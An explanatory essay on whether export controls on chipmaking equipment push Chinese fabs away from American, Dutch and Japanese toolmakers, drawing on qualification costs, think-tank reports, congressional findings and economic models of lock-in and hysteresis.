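# Do Export Controls Weaken Chip Toolmakers' Hold on Chinese Customers?

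## How fabs become tied to their toolmakers, and what the controls restrict

Fabs are factories that use semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that turn blank silicon wafers into chips. Five toolmakers lead the world market, according to TechInsights' *WFE Market Share Summary*: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. China is the largest market for their machines. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence, which the government often refuses, before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. Since 2018 the US government, joined in part by Japan and the Netherlands, has used these controls to keep the most capable equipment away from Chinese fabs.

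US toolmakers object that export controls cost them future sales as well as immediate ones. A fab that has approved a machine tends to keep buying it, and the companies argue that the controls push Chinese fabs to switch suppliers. The controls still allow many sales to China.

### The machines and who makes them

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, prints a pattern on it, removes what the pattern leaves exposed and cleans the wafer. It repeats this cycle dozens of times, and an advanced chip takes many hundreds of separate steps. Engineers classify manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometres (nm) that once gave the size of a feature on the chip and now mostly marks a generation. Nodes of 28 nm and above count as mature or "legacy", and cars and appliances still use huge numbers of chips made on them. AI processors need advanced nodes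 such as 7 nm or 5 nm.

DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?* explains that the leading toolmaker varies by type of machine, and Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives more detail.

| Machine | What it does to the wafer | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML, then Nikon |
| Deposition | Adds thin films of metal, insulator or other material | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
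| Etch | Cuts the printed pattern into the film beneath | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Cleaning | Removes residue and particles between steps | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |
| Ion implantation | Shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | US companies, Applied Materials among them |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface before the next layer | Applied Materials |
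| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions, leaving the wafer as it was | KLA |

Lithography is the hardest of these to copy. ASML alone makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are one step down. Among established suppliers, only ASML and Nikon make the best of these, called immersion scanners.

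American companies are strongest in the other machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that in 2024 they had 61 percent of world sales in deposition, 60 percent in polishing and 59 percent in dry etch, the main kind of etching used for advanced chips. Chinese companies have also made the most progress in these machines. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts their share of the world market in 2025 at 12.6 percent in polishing, 10.2 percent in etch and clean, 9.8 percent in deposition and 0.2 percent in lithography. So a Chinese fab is most likely to find a domestic substitute for an American company's machine, and has almost no chance of finding one for ASML's.

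### Chinese buyers and Chinese suppliers

SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes chips to other firms' designs. Hua Hong is also a foundry but works mainly at mature nodes. The other two large buyers make memory. YMTC produces NAND flash, which stores data, and CXMT produces DRAM, the working memory of computers. CXMT also leads China's attempt to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors depend on. YMTC and CXMT are both expanding and, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, have sped up equipment purchases.

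The most prominent Chinese toolmaker is Naura, a state-backed company that makes etchers, deposition machines and other tools. It ranked eighth among toolmakers worldwide by sales in 2022 and fifth in 2025, according to Japanese survey data reported in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). AMEC is best known for etchers, Piotech for deposition machines, and ACM Research, an American-registered company that operates mainly in Shanghai, for cleaning machines. SMEE makes lithography machines but has sold only older types in any number. Even in i-line machines, which serve legacy production, CSET put its market share at 4 percent.

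These companies sell mostly to Chinese fabs for mature nodes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) describes them as able to meet demand at mature and mid-range nodes but not yet competitive across the leading edge. AMEC is a partial exception. According to Lin, it has supplied etchers for the 7 nm and 5 nm lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, though not for the finest features. TSMC was free to buy any etcher, so a Chinese machine can evidently win approval at a demanding fab without export controls blocking rival machines.

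### Why a fab keeps a machine it has approved

Once a fab can make a product at a good yield, meaning that enough of the chips on each wafer work, it stops changing how it makes that product. The process of record specifies the recipe for every step and the machines that may run it. Before using a different machine for a step, the fab must qualify it by testing until its engineers are satisfied that the machine performs the step correctly on wafer after wafer and that the finished chips work and last.

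The fab cannot sell the wafers it uses for testing, and they take up time on other machines that could have been processing saleable ones. Testing also takes engineers' time. Two etchers from different makers will not cut the same shape at the same settings, so the engineers have to find new ones, and a slightly different cut may then disrupt the deposition step that follows. Customers may also want to repeat their own tests, particularly if the chips go into cars.

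Yield is the larger worry because small losses compound over hundreds of steps. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins 0.01 percent of the chips, about 95 percent survive (0.9999 to the 500th power). If each step ruins 0.1 percent, only 61 percent survive. A fab therefore needs every step to be nearly perfect, but small flaws are hard to detect. On wafers of 500 chips, a step that ruins one chip in a thousand spoils, on average, one chip for every two wafers, so engineers have to run many wafers to tell a slightly bad machine from a good one.

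Fabs rarely publish what they spend on qualifying a machine, so the numbers in this example are made up. A fab that sells $120 million of chips a month is considering replacing the ten approved machines it uses for one step, which are $5 million each, with substitutes at $4 million each, a saving of $10 million. If the fab loses 1 percent of its chips by switching, it loses $1.2 million a month, which cancels the saving in a little over eight months. The machines may run for ten years or more. A discount has to be very large to be worth that risk. The risk is the core of what economists call a switching cost, which is whatever a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier. The advantage that a switching cost gives the existing supplier is called lock-in.

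Service also ties a fab to its toolmaker, because a fab that leaves its supplier loses that supplier's help. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the big toolmakers train fabs' staff. Before October 2022, they could also help advanced Chinese fabs plan the building, install and repair machines, and find out why a step was going wrong. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers also did contract research on new processes for Chinese clients.

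Toolmakers also learn from fabs, which makes it harder for newcomers to compete. A toolmaker improves its machine by seeing how it behaves in volume production, but the machine can't get into volume production until it is good enough. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) names the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese machines at advanced nodes. For example, a state-owned company in Shanghai began building an immersion scanner in July 2026. According to a commentary on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), the first units are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on their lines, with about five planned for 2026 and about twenty for 2027. Even if those numbers hold, the machines will still have to qualify for a fab's process of record after delivery.

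These ties are stronger on some production lines than on others. An established line with a good yield has the most to lose from a change. A new line has to go through qualification anyway, so trying another supplier there costs less, although a fab that copies an existing line will usually copy its list of machines too. Chinese chipmakers have been building many new lines. Doubts about the present supplier also weaken the case for keeping it. In the example above, keeping the current supplier carried no risk. If the approved machines or their spare parts might stop arriving, it does carry a risk, and an idle line loses far more than 1 percent of its chips.

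### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the American rules. The oldest of the controls discussed here is the Entity List, which names companies and other bodies that the government believes are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to sell them the goods the listing covers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that a listing has applied only to the parts of a company it names, so unnamed subsidiaries could keep buying.

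The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to specified goods made outside the United States using US technology, software or equipment. A toolmaker in a third country may therefore need a US licence to ship a machine to China, even if the machine never enters the United States. A separate restriction bars "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, even if the machine they would be working on is not itself controlled. When this restriction took effect in October 2022, ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms who held US citizenship had to consider whether to keep their jobs, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*.

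The United States had long let China buy older chipmaking equipment while keeping the newest for allies, as a 2002 government review explicitly noted. In April 2018, it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. The cutoff did not make chipmaking machines harder to sell, but CSIS, in its study of allied controls, describes it as the moment when China's leaders concluded they had to pursue self-reliance in earnest, although China had set official targets for domestic machines as early as 2015.

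The first important move on equipment came in July 2019, when the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. ASML could still sell DUV machines, including immersion scanners, and these were enough for SMIC to reach 7 nm, though less economically than with EUV.

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, barring items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. SMIC could still obtain equipment for 14 nm and above. The word "uniquely" left further room for sales, since many etching and deposition machines can be used for both older and newer nodes. The Congressional Research Service cites a congressional tally of more than $100 billion in exports to Huawei and SMIC approved under licence between November 2020 and April 2021, though some of these may not have shipped.

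The rule of 7 October 2022 extended controls from individual companies to all of China. It covered equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, and NAND with 128 layers or more, and BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. It also introduced the restriction on US persons and a wider foreign direct product rule. The rule did not restrict less advanced production, so US companies could still sell machines to a Chinese 28 nm line and send engineers to service them. The controls were unilateral at that point, and American officials admitted that they would lose effect over time if other countries did not join.

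Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States with controls of their own. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch began to require licences for certain advanced machines that September, according to a Caixin Global (2025) timeline. Neither set matched the American one exactly, and both left most mature-node equipment unrestricted. BIS revised its own rule in October 2023. It adjusted the list of machines, extended some licence requirements to sites anywhere in the world that act for companies headquartered in China, and made exceptions for some foreign-owned fabs in China. It also confirmed that the controls did not cover photomasks or certain testing equipment.

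GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) explains that BIS issued these rules in a form it could enforce before the public comment period closed, partly to prevent stockpiling. Chinese fabs stockpiled anyway. They could see the rules coming, since the talks with Japan and the Netherlands alone took months.

In December 2024 the controls were extended further into ordinary chip production. BIS added 140 entities to its list, including Hwatsing, China's main maker of polishing machines, and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It also controlled some "node-agnostic" machines, which serve both legacy and advanced lines. Countries with similar controls, mainly Japan and the Netherlands, benefited from exemptions. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group expected both to tighten their own rules in return. Many sales were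 still allowed. BIS created a licence exception for less advanced equipment at certain restricted fabs, and CXMT, which was still off the Entity List in September 2025, could buy American machines.

That pattern matters for the toolmakers' claim because the law has shut US companies out of advanced Chinese lines, where Chinese machines are weakest, but mostly lets them compete on mature lines, where Chinese machines are strongest. If US companies are losing approved positions on mature lines, legal bans can explain only part of the loss. Customers' fear of further bans might explain some of the rest, as might cheaper or better Chinese machines.

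The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 gave some support to that fear. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, whether or not BIS had named it. Hsiao reported in *Applied Materials warns of revenue hit from expanded US export blacklist* that the company expected to lose about $110 million of revenue in the quarter then under way and $600 million in its 2026 financial year. Those sums roughly indicate how much one American company had been selling to customers that the list had not previously covered.

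The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. China responded by suspending its own export controls on 16 US entities for two more months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the same round of talks. For now, unnamed affiliates can buy what the other rules allow, but a fab choosing machines for the next ten years can count on the suspension for only about five more weeks.

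The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to AI chips and checks on who designs the chips that foundries make. The summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new restrictions on fab equipment. Pressure on mature-node sales has come instead from the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, and from a separate 2026 order concerning Hua Hong.

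## The toolmakers' argument and the case against it

Well before the October 2022 rule, the industry was warning that export controls would drive customers away. In August 2020, a week after the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei, SEMI (2020), a trade association of more than 2,400 companies in the electronics supply chain, published an objection. It said that a narrower rule from May had already cost American suppliers $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. It warned that wider restrictions would make foreign customers see American supply as unreliable and call for "design-out", the deliberate removal of one country's technology from a supply chain.

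The sum is small, enough for three or four etchers at the $5 million per machine assumed earlier, but the kind of customer lost matters more. The May rule required licences for certain chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei on American machines, so a fab with fewer American machines was freer to choose its customers. If SEMI described the lost buyers correctly, they could legally have bought American machines but chose not to. The toolmakers' argument is about losses of this kind, which officials don't expect because they still allow the sales.

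The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, made a fuller case to BIS in January 2024. It said that foreign customers not directly affected by the rules were avoiding American components and machines because they feared these would "taint" their own products and expose them to rules they could not fully understand. It also argued that when controls cover only the most advanced goods, a would-be rival has to spend a great deal to win a small market, so it usually stays behind the leaders and relies on sales at the low end of its home market. Extending controls to less advanced goods, it said, gives the rival a much larger protected market and makes heavy investment profitable.

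By that reasoning, the existing controls should have helped Chinese toolmakers only modestly, because they mostly leave American companies free to sell to mature lines. The controls would have helped more only if mature fabs also avoided American machines out of caution. The association described something similar, saying that limits on servicing were forcing producers of older chips to replace their American machines. But CSIS's study of allied controls says that servicing mature lines was still legal in November 2024. The complaint may hold for older machines in buildings that also make advanced chips, for some fabs on the Entity List, or for suppliers that avoid even legal servicing out of caution. The association did not say which of these it meant.

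### Five claims

The filings run several claims together. Each of these could be true or false on its own:

1. Controls give Chinese fabs a reason to qualify substitutes that they would otherwise have left untested.
2. Qualification gives the makers of those substitutes production wafers to run, in volume.
3. Volume exposes faults and pays for fixing them, so the machines improve.
4. Fabs that have switched do not return, even if the United States lifts the controls.
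5. The United States loses leverage as well as sales, because it cannot threaten to withhold a machine that the customer no longer needs.

If Chinese fabs would have qualified the same Chinese machines in the same year without the controls, Chinese toolmakers would still learn from the volume, but the controls would not be the cause. If the fabs qualified Chinese substitutes only for mature production lines, American companies could lose a lot of business while the US government kept its hold over advanced chips.

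The trade associations focus mostly on the first claim and on the damage to American companies' revenue and research. They say much less about whether customers come back. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited machine tools and satellites as industries where earlier controls may have changed what customers bought. In a passage about licensing, it also said that finding a second source for semiconductor products is "difficult and expensive, and therefore rarely occurs". It wanted BIS to license competing suppliers at the same time, so that none would win a customer permanently by getting its licence first.

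If changing supplier is hard, a fab that has left will be slow to return, but it should also have been slow to leave. The argument works only if the controls frighten customers enough to make them switch despite the difficulty, and lifting the controls doesn't attract them enough to switch back. That may well be true, but it is an assumption in the filings.

On leverage, the association argued that Chinese machines fall outside the jurisdiction and oversight of the United States and its allies. American engineers in a Chinese fab can see roughly what it is doing, but they have no reason to be there once the fab uses Chinese machines.

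### What the companies tell investors

In the filings, revenue from China is called critical to American companies, but executives have sounded calmer in front of investors. Asked about the 2022 controls, Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, said it "doesn't matter that much" whether customers invest in China, since they would move the investment elsewhere. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China were shut out, the fabs "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary disruption. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quoted both men in October 2025 as evidence that the industry could do without the Chinese market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and has no separate China element in its models.

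Executives want investors to stay calm and officials to worry, so neither version is strong evidence. The two versions also rest on different assumptions about Chinese substitutes for foreign machines. The investors' version holds if a Chinese fab that can't get foreign machines never opens, and another chipmaker makes its chips on machines from the same few toolmakers. But if the fab opens with Chinese machines, it leaves no unmet demand for other chipmakers to fill. Wallace and Wennink were in effect assuming that Chinese machines would not be good enough, while the trade associations were telling the government that they soon would be.

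More recent statements are gloomier, though they mostly concern sales that the law forbids. Gary Dickerson, the head of Applied Materials, said on an earnings call that several rule changes in 2025 had shrunk the market open to the company in China, according to TrendForce. China still made up 28 percent of its systems and services revenue that financial year. Lam Research expects China's share of its revenue to fall below 30 percent in 2026, from 43 percent in a recent quarter, according to The Next Web. Such a fall could come from bans, Chinese substitutes, a lull after stockpiling, or faster growth in other countries.

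Even an honest toolmaker would have trouble knowing why it lost an order. It can see that the order went to Naura, but it isn't present when the fab decides. The fab's purchasing manager may blame export controls because they were the reason, because that is easier than haggling over the price, or because a local official has told the fab to buy Chinese. All these pressures grew during the same years, so isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing what the same fab would have bought without them, which no one has observed.

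The toolmakers also have a lot at stake. The five largest got 39 percent of their worldwide revenue from China in 2024, according to the House committee. Their statements are good evidence of what they fear and want. In the filings, they asked for faster licensing, longer grace periods and equal treatment with foreign rivals. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight as evidence of what is happening, and both sides have made some.

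### Two CSIS reports in one week

In November 2024 CSIS published two reports a week apart that reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same machines. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the controls speed up design-out and so weaken the American lead. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection and measurement machines, funded their work. Gregory Allen, who wrote the study of allied controls, argues that China was going to pursue its own machines whatever the United States did. RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, funded Allen's work. Allen thanks Reinsch for reviewing a draft.

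China's government had wanted to replace American machines for decades, but its fabs frequently ignored that wish and bought the best equipment available, which was often American. Reinsch and colleagues begin with this fact, which complicates Allen's argument. The controls made American supply look unreliable, which gave the fabs a commercial reason to follow the government's policy.

In their account, fabs replace American machines with Chinese ones where they can, and otherwise with machines from toolmakers in third countries. They found signs of this in deposition, etch, process control (inspection and measurement) and chip testing. Much of the evidence comes from interviews. Several American toolmakers said they had rapidly lost share in Chinese fabs to third-country suppliers after the controls. Others in the industry described foreign competitors that advertised their freedom from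 American rules, and a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components from its machines to avoid those rules. Dutch and Japanese companies could also keep engineers on site where American companies could not.

Some companies interviewed for the report also said that Chinese officials were ordering fabs to buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, even where yield would suffer. These orders give fabs a second reason to buy Chinese equipment, although the report presents them as evidence against the controls. Officials could issue such orders whether or not Washington restricted anything. To blame the controls, the report would have to show that they prompted the orders, and its main evidence for that is the timing.

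The report acknowledges that there is too little public data to estimate how much business has gone to third-country suppliers. It suggests that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers and count, among other things, the Chinese tenders they win and lose. Industry participants said that companies hesitate to discuss such losses because they fear how investors will react. The report does not oppose every control. It accepts the ban on EUV machines because China has no other source and cannot quickly develop one.

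According to the report, Chinese customers' shift away from American suppliers is unlikely to reverse entirely even if the United States relaxes its controls, because Chinese toolmakers have made progress and fabs have lost trust in American suppliers. Both reasons are plausible, but the report doesn't track any group of customers after a control is lifted, so this remains a forecast.

Allen replies that people confuse wanting better machines with being able to make them. China's goal predates the controls, and Chinese toolmakers' spending on research was growing very fast both before and after they began. The growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which doesn't fit the claim that controls set off a boom. Allen's preferred explanation is that the early controls, from 2018 to 2020, made China keener to replace foreign machines without stopping its toolmakers from buying American components or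 hiring American experts. On this account, the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help but could add little to China's motivation, which was already near its limit. Allen also suggests that Chinese fabs were stockpiling so many foreign machines that they needed fewer domestic ones for a while, and says the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The two reports agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Allen defends the controls but concedes a good part of the toolmakers' first claim. He calls the evidence strong that controls increased the desire of both the Chinese government and Chinese companies for better local equipment. YMTC, for instance, began replacing American machines in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. Allen also reports that Chinese customers now require some suppliers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains. Reinsch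 had conceded in a CSIS column, *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, that the controls did not change China's policy. He wrote that they "no doubt accelerated" China's efforts, but that whether they were causing design-out "remains more of a mystery".

They disagree about whether that stronger desire produced better machines sooner. Allen's distinction between desire and capability is weaker than it looks. It works for a government's desire, since money alone does not make a good etcher, but a fab also decides whether a toolmaker gets production wafers to learn from. If fear makes a manager accept a trial he would once have refused, the toolmaker gains knowledge that no subsidy could have bought. Research budgets, Allen's main evidence, don't measure that kind of learning. Reinsch and colleagues, by contrast, count the customers that Chinese toolmakers gained but make little attempt to weigh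 them against the American components and advice that the same toolmakers lost.

How much the controls cost a toolmaker depends on when its customers would otherwise have switched suppliers. Suppose an American company sells $200 million of machines a year to a Chinese fab, and the fab switches to a Chinese supplier in 2026 because of the controls. If the fab would otherwise have switched in 2027, the controls cost the company $200 million in sales. If it would have switched in 2032, they cost $1.2 billion, and if it would never have switched, the loss has no obvious end. Allen's evidence that China always meant to replace foreign machines makes the last case less likely, but neither that evidence nor the interviews show whether fabs would have switched as early as 2027 or as late as 2032.

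### Solar cells, electric cars and submarines

Allen uses examples from other industries to argue that China can overtake foreign suppliers without any push from export controls. The United States never restricted exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips. In electric cars, Tesla began a major expansion into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. More than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory now come from within China, according to a Chinese state newspaper that Allen quotes. The suppliers Tesla helped build up also serve its Chinese competitors.

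These cases refute the idea that China replaces foreign suppliers only when the United States forces it to. They do not show that controls make no difference, because controls could still speed up replacement that would have happened anyway. Allen makes the same point and presents the examples as a warning against drawing conclusions from anecdotes.

They are also two industries in which China succeeded. In chipmaking equipment itself, Chinese companies had access to foreign goods but remained far behind. Before 2018 Chinese fabs could buy most machines freely, and the government had been calling for self-sufficiency in chips since 2006. Yet as late as 2020 Chinese toolmakers had only about 6 percent of their home market, according to figures that the House committee cites. Allen attributes this to chipmaking machines being far more complex than solar equipment. He is probably right, but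 that weakens the comparison, since the speed of China's rise in an easier industry is weak evidence of how fast it would have risen in a harder one.

McGuire (2025), another defender of the controls, draws the same distinction in *Protecting the Foundation*. He told a House subcommittee that chipmaking machines are so complicated that China has struggled to repeat its success in solar panels and batteries. McGuire helped develop export control policy at the White House and the State Department, so he has a stake in how that policy is judged. If he is right, China is less certain to succeed in chipmaking equipment than the solar case implies, and a push from frightened customers could matter more.

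The Tesla story even supports part of the toolmakers' argument. Chinese parts makers improved because a demanding customer gave them large orders and told them what was wrong with their products. The toolmakers fear that Chinese fabs will now do the same for Naura and AMEC. Tesla chose its Chinese suppliers willingly, to build cheaper cars, while the fabs may be turning to theirs partly out of fear, but suppliers learn from the orders either way. Allen instead concludes that foreign companies build up their own competitors by working closely with Chinese partners. American toolmakers did some of this too when they trained fabs' engineers and helped develop new processes.

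Allen uses a thought experiment about submarines to challenge the claim that selling to China protects the American lead. If the United States let China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it liked, then by the toolmakers' logic the sales would fund American research and weaken China's reason to invest in its own submarines. Allen argues that China would instead take the submarines apart, copy what it could and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the supply to last.

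The navy comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that sales alone would make China give up, but it is weaker as a model of a fab. A navy does not have to sell anything at a profit, and its one owner cares about independence more than cost. A fab that installs a worse machine loses chips every day. State ownership makes the comparison somewhat stronger, since the House committee found that state-owned companies supplied 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Yet Chinese fabs, many of them state-owned, kept buying American machines for years against official policy. How well the comparison holds for a given fab depends on how much say its managers have.

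### Critics and defenders since 2024

In October 2025, Reinsch and Junusova extended the critics' argument to chip design software in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, again finding that the rules push China to rely less on American technology.

In the same month, the House Select Committee on the CCP published its investigation of the five largest toolmakers. Its members from both parties want tighter controls. The committee agreed with Allen that China will pursue its own machines "regardless of any export restrictions or relaxations thereof". But it also accepted the toolmakers' account of how Chinese machines improve, writing that Chinese toolmakers cannot succeed without many customers who keep adopting their machines and giving engineering feedback.

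It used this to argue for the opposite policy. It argued that narrow controls suit Chinese toolmakers, because they can start with the few machines that fabs can't import while foreign equipment keeps the rest of the line running and the chips selling. They can then replace the other foreign machines one at a time, learning from busy fabs. A ban on nearly everything would force China to develop every type of machine at once, while its fab industry was shrinking for lack of equipment.

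The committee's argument about narrow controls is persuasive, and it supports the toolmakers' case more than the committee might like. Its argument about a broad ban depends on a prediction that the fabs would shrink. According to McGuire, a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a generation that reached the market in 2004, so a ban would hurt the fabs severely at first. But every surviving fab would then have a very strong reason to qualify Chinese machines, and the Chinese state could pay fabs to stay open while the machines improved. The committee gave no example of a broad ban that had slowed an industry in this way.

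The committee also says that selling machines to China speeds up the development of Chinese substitutes, while the toolmakers say that refusing to sell them does. Both can be true, because sales give Chinese engineers machines to study and keep the fabs that test domestic equipment in business, while refusals give those fabs a reason to test it. Neither side has measured which effect is larger.

The two camps mostly agree about third-country suppliers. McGuire told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies had filled gaps left by American ones and taken market share from them. The committee's own data support this. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from restricted Chinese companies between 2022 and 2024, while the three American companies' sales to those customers fell by 56 percent. Industry groups had long asked for allied controls to match American ones, and supporters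 of tighter controls now ask for the same. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with America's. It had not become law by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Manufacturing Dive quoted its Senate sponsor, Andy Kim, as saying that the act "levels the competitive landscape".

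Matching controls would be fairer to American companies, but they could make it easier for Chinese toolmakers to find customers. While Tokyo Electron can still sell to a Chinese fab, a manager who distrusts American supply can buy a good Japanese machine instead, and Chinese toolmakers learn nothing from that order. If the Japanese machine is unavailable, the fab must buy a Chinese one or go without.

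Others who favour tighter controls worry less about lost customers than about the machines China already has. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that Chinese firms are learning to make near-frontier chips on several hundred older DUV machines. They want the United States and its allies to restrict further purchases and upgrades. This is a serious objection to the toolmakers' claim about leverage, because a machine sold to keep a customer dependent also makes chips, and the dependence is useful only if the seller is willing to cut the customer off at some point.

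Several lawmakers want export controls to depend on whether China has a substitute. The chairmen of the House China and Foreign Affairs committees asked the administration to ban sales of virtually all chipmaking machines except those that China can make itself, Tom's Hardware reported. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have agencies develop a way to determine whether any "country of concern" makes a comparable machine in high volume. Under such a rule, American companies could sell a type of machine only after a Chinese competitor was established in that market. If customers who have switched do not return, the permission would bring American companies few sales. If they do return, the Chinese toolmaker would lose orders while it was still counting on them to improve its machines.

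## What economic theory predicts about switching and switching back

The toolmakers' argument works only if a fab that has spent money switching suppliers won't spend more to switch back. Economists showed in the 1980s that this can be a reasonable choice for a customer, though they had banks, consumer brands and exporters in mind rather than chip factories. Their models also show when a customer does switch back, which the trade associations' filings mostly leave out.

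### How lock-in works, and how it wears off

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) describes a kind of switching cost that arises when a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. Qualification fits this description almost exactly.

The simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2007), has one customer who buys twice and two identical sellers. As an illustration, suppose a machine costs $5 million to build and switching suppliers costs the customer, a fab, $1 million. The seller that wins the first order can charge almost $6 million for the second, because the fab would have to pay the rival $5 million plus the $1 million switching cost. Both sellers expect this, so they compete for the first order until its price falls to $4 million. The fab pays $10 million in total, the same as if switching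 were free.

Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs in real markets tend to raise prices and profits, but they say few studies have measured these costs directly. They cite Greenstein (1993), which examined a purchase somewhat like that of a chipmaking machine. It found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to stay with their existing vendor, even after allowing for other reasons that vendor might have suited them.

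The two-purchase model assumes that the seller will be able to deliver the second machine. If there is a 10% chance that Washington will have barred the American seller by then, its expected profit from the second sale falls to $0.9 million, and it can cut its first price only to $4.1 million. A Chinese rival with an equally good machine can still cut its price to $4 million. The fab has much more at stake than this $100,000 difference, since it may be left with a production line it can't extend or repair.

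Lock-in can also keep newcomers out. In *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) showed that an entrant can fail to win customers when established sellers have large customer bases or switching costs are high. This is especially hard on a new toolmaker, which needs customers for revenue and for the wafers it uses to improve its machine. But Farrell and Klemperer explain that switching costs mainly hinder an entrant that must win many customers from other firms. A seller with many locked-in customers is tempted to keep its price high, which leaves room for a small entrant that sells only to new customers.

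Because China is adding so many new production lines, these models suggest that Chinese toolmakers would gain some market share even without export controls. A rise in their share is therefore not enough to prove that the controls have weakened foreign toolmakers' hold on Chinese customers.

The same models also suggest that lost market share can come back. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Beggs and Klemperer (1992) in which two sellers compete over many periods for old and new customers. After a shock, each seller's share moves back towards its long-run level:

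share after *t* periods = long-run share + λᵗ × (share just after the shock − long-run share)

Here λ, the fraction of the gap that remains after each period, is well below one half. If a company's long-run market share is 60 percent, a ban cuts its current share to 20 percent, and λ is 0.3, the 40-point gap shrinks to 12 points one period after the ban ends and to under 4 points after two. The gap closes because new customers keep arriving, and the seller with fewer existing customers has more reason to offer them low prices.

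Lock-in alone therefore does not make a loss permanent. But if a seller's costs fall as it grows, a small lead can widen until one seller has the whole market. The toolmakers make this kind of argument when they claim that volume improves Chinese machines, and most of their prediction about permanent loss depends on it.

### Why a choice can outlast its reason

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) explains how it can arise even when everyone acts rationally. Dixit considered a firm deciding whether to enter a market where the price moves unpredictably and the firm can't recover the cost of entry by leaving.

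In an example of Dixit's model, a firm spends $4 to enter for each unit it can make in a year, and $1 to make each unit. Interest is 2.5 percent, and the price typically moves by about 10 percent a year. By simple accounting, the firm would enter when the price reaches $1.10, which covers production and interest, and leave when it drops below $1.00. In the model, it enters only at about $1.47 and stays until the price falls to about $0.77. The firm delays both moves because the price may soon reverse, and it would then regret the expense of moving too early. Between those two prices, whether the firm is in the market depends on what the price did before.

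Baldwin and Krugman (1989), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, applied the idea to the dollar, which rose steeply in the early 1980s and then fell again. The strong dollar made it worthwhile for foreign firms to pay to set up in the American market. When the dollar fell, they had already spent that money, so they had reason to stay even if entering would no longer have been worthwhile. Only a large swing has this effect, because a small one doesn't bring new firms in.

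A Chinese fab faces a similar choice about whether to use a substitute. The entry cost is the cost of qualifying the substitute, and the fluctuating variable is the risk that Washington will cut the fab off.

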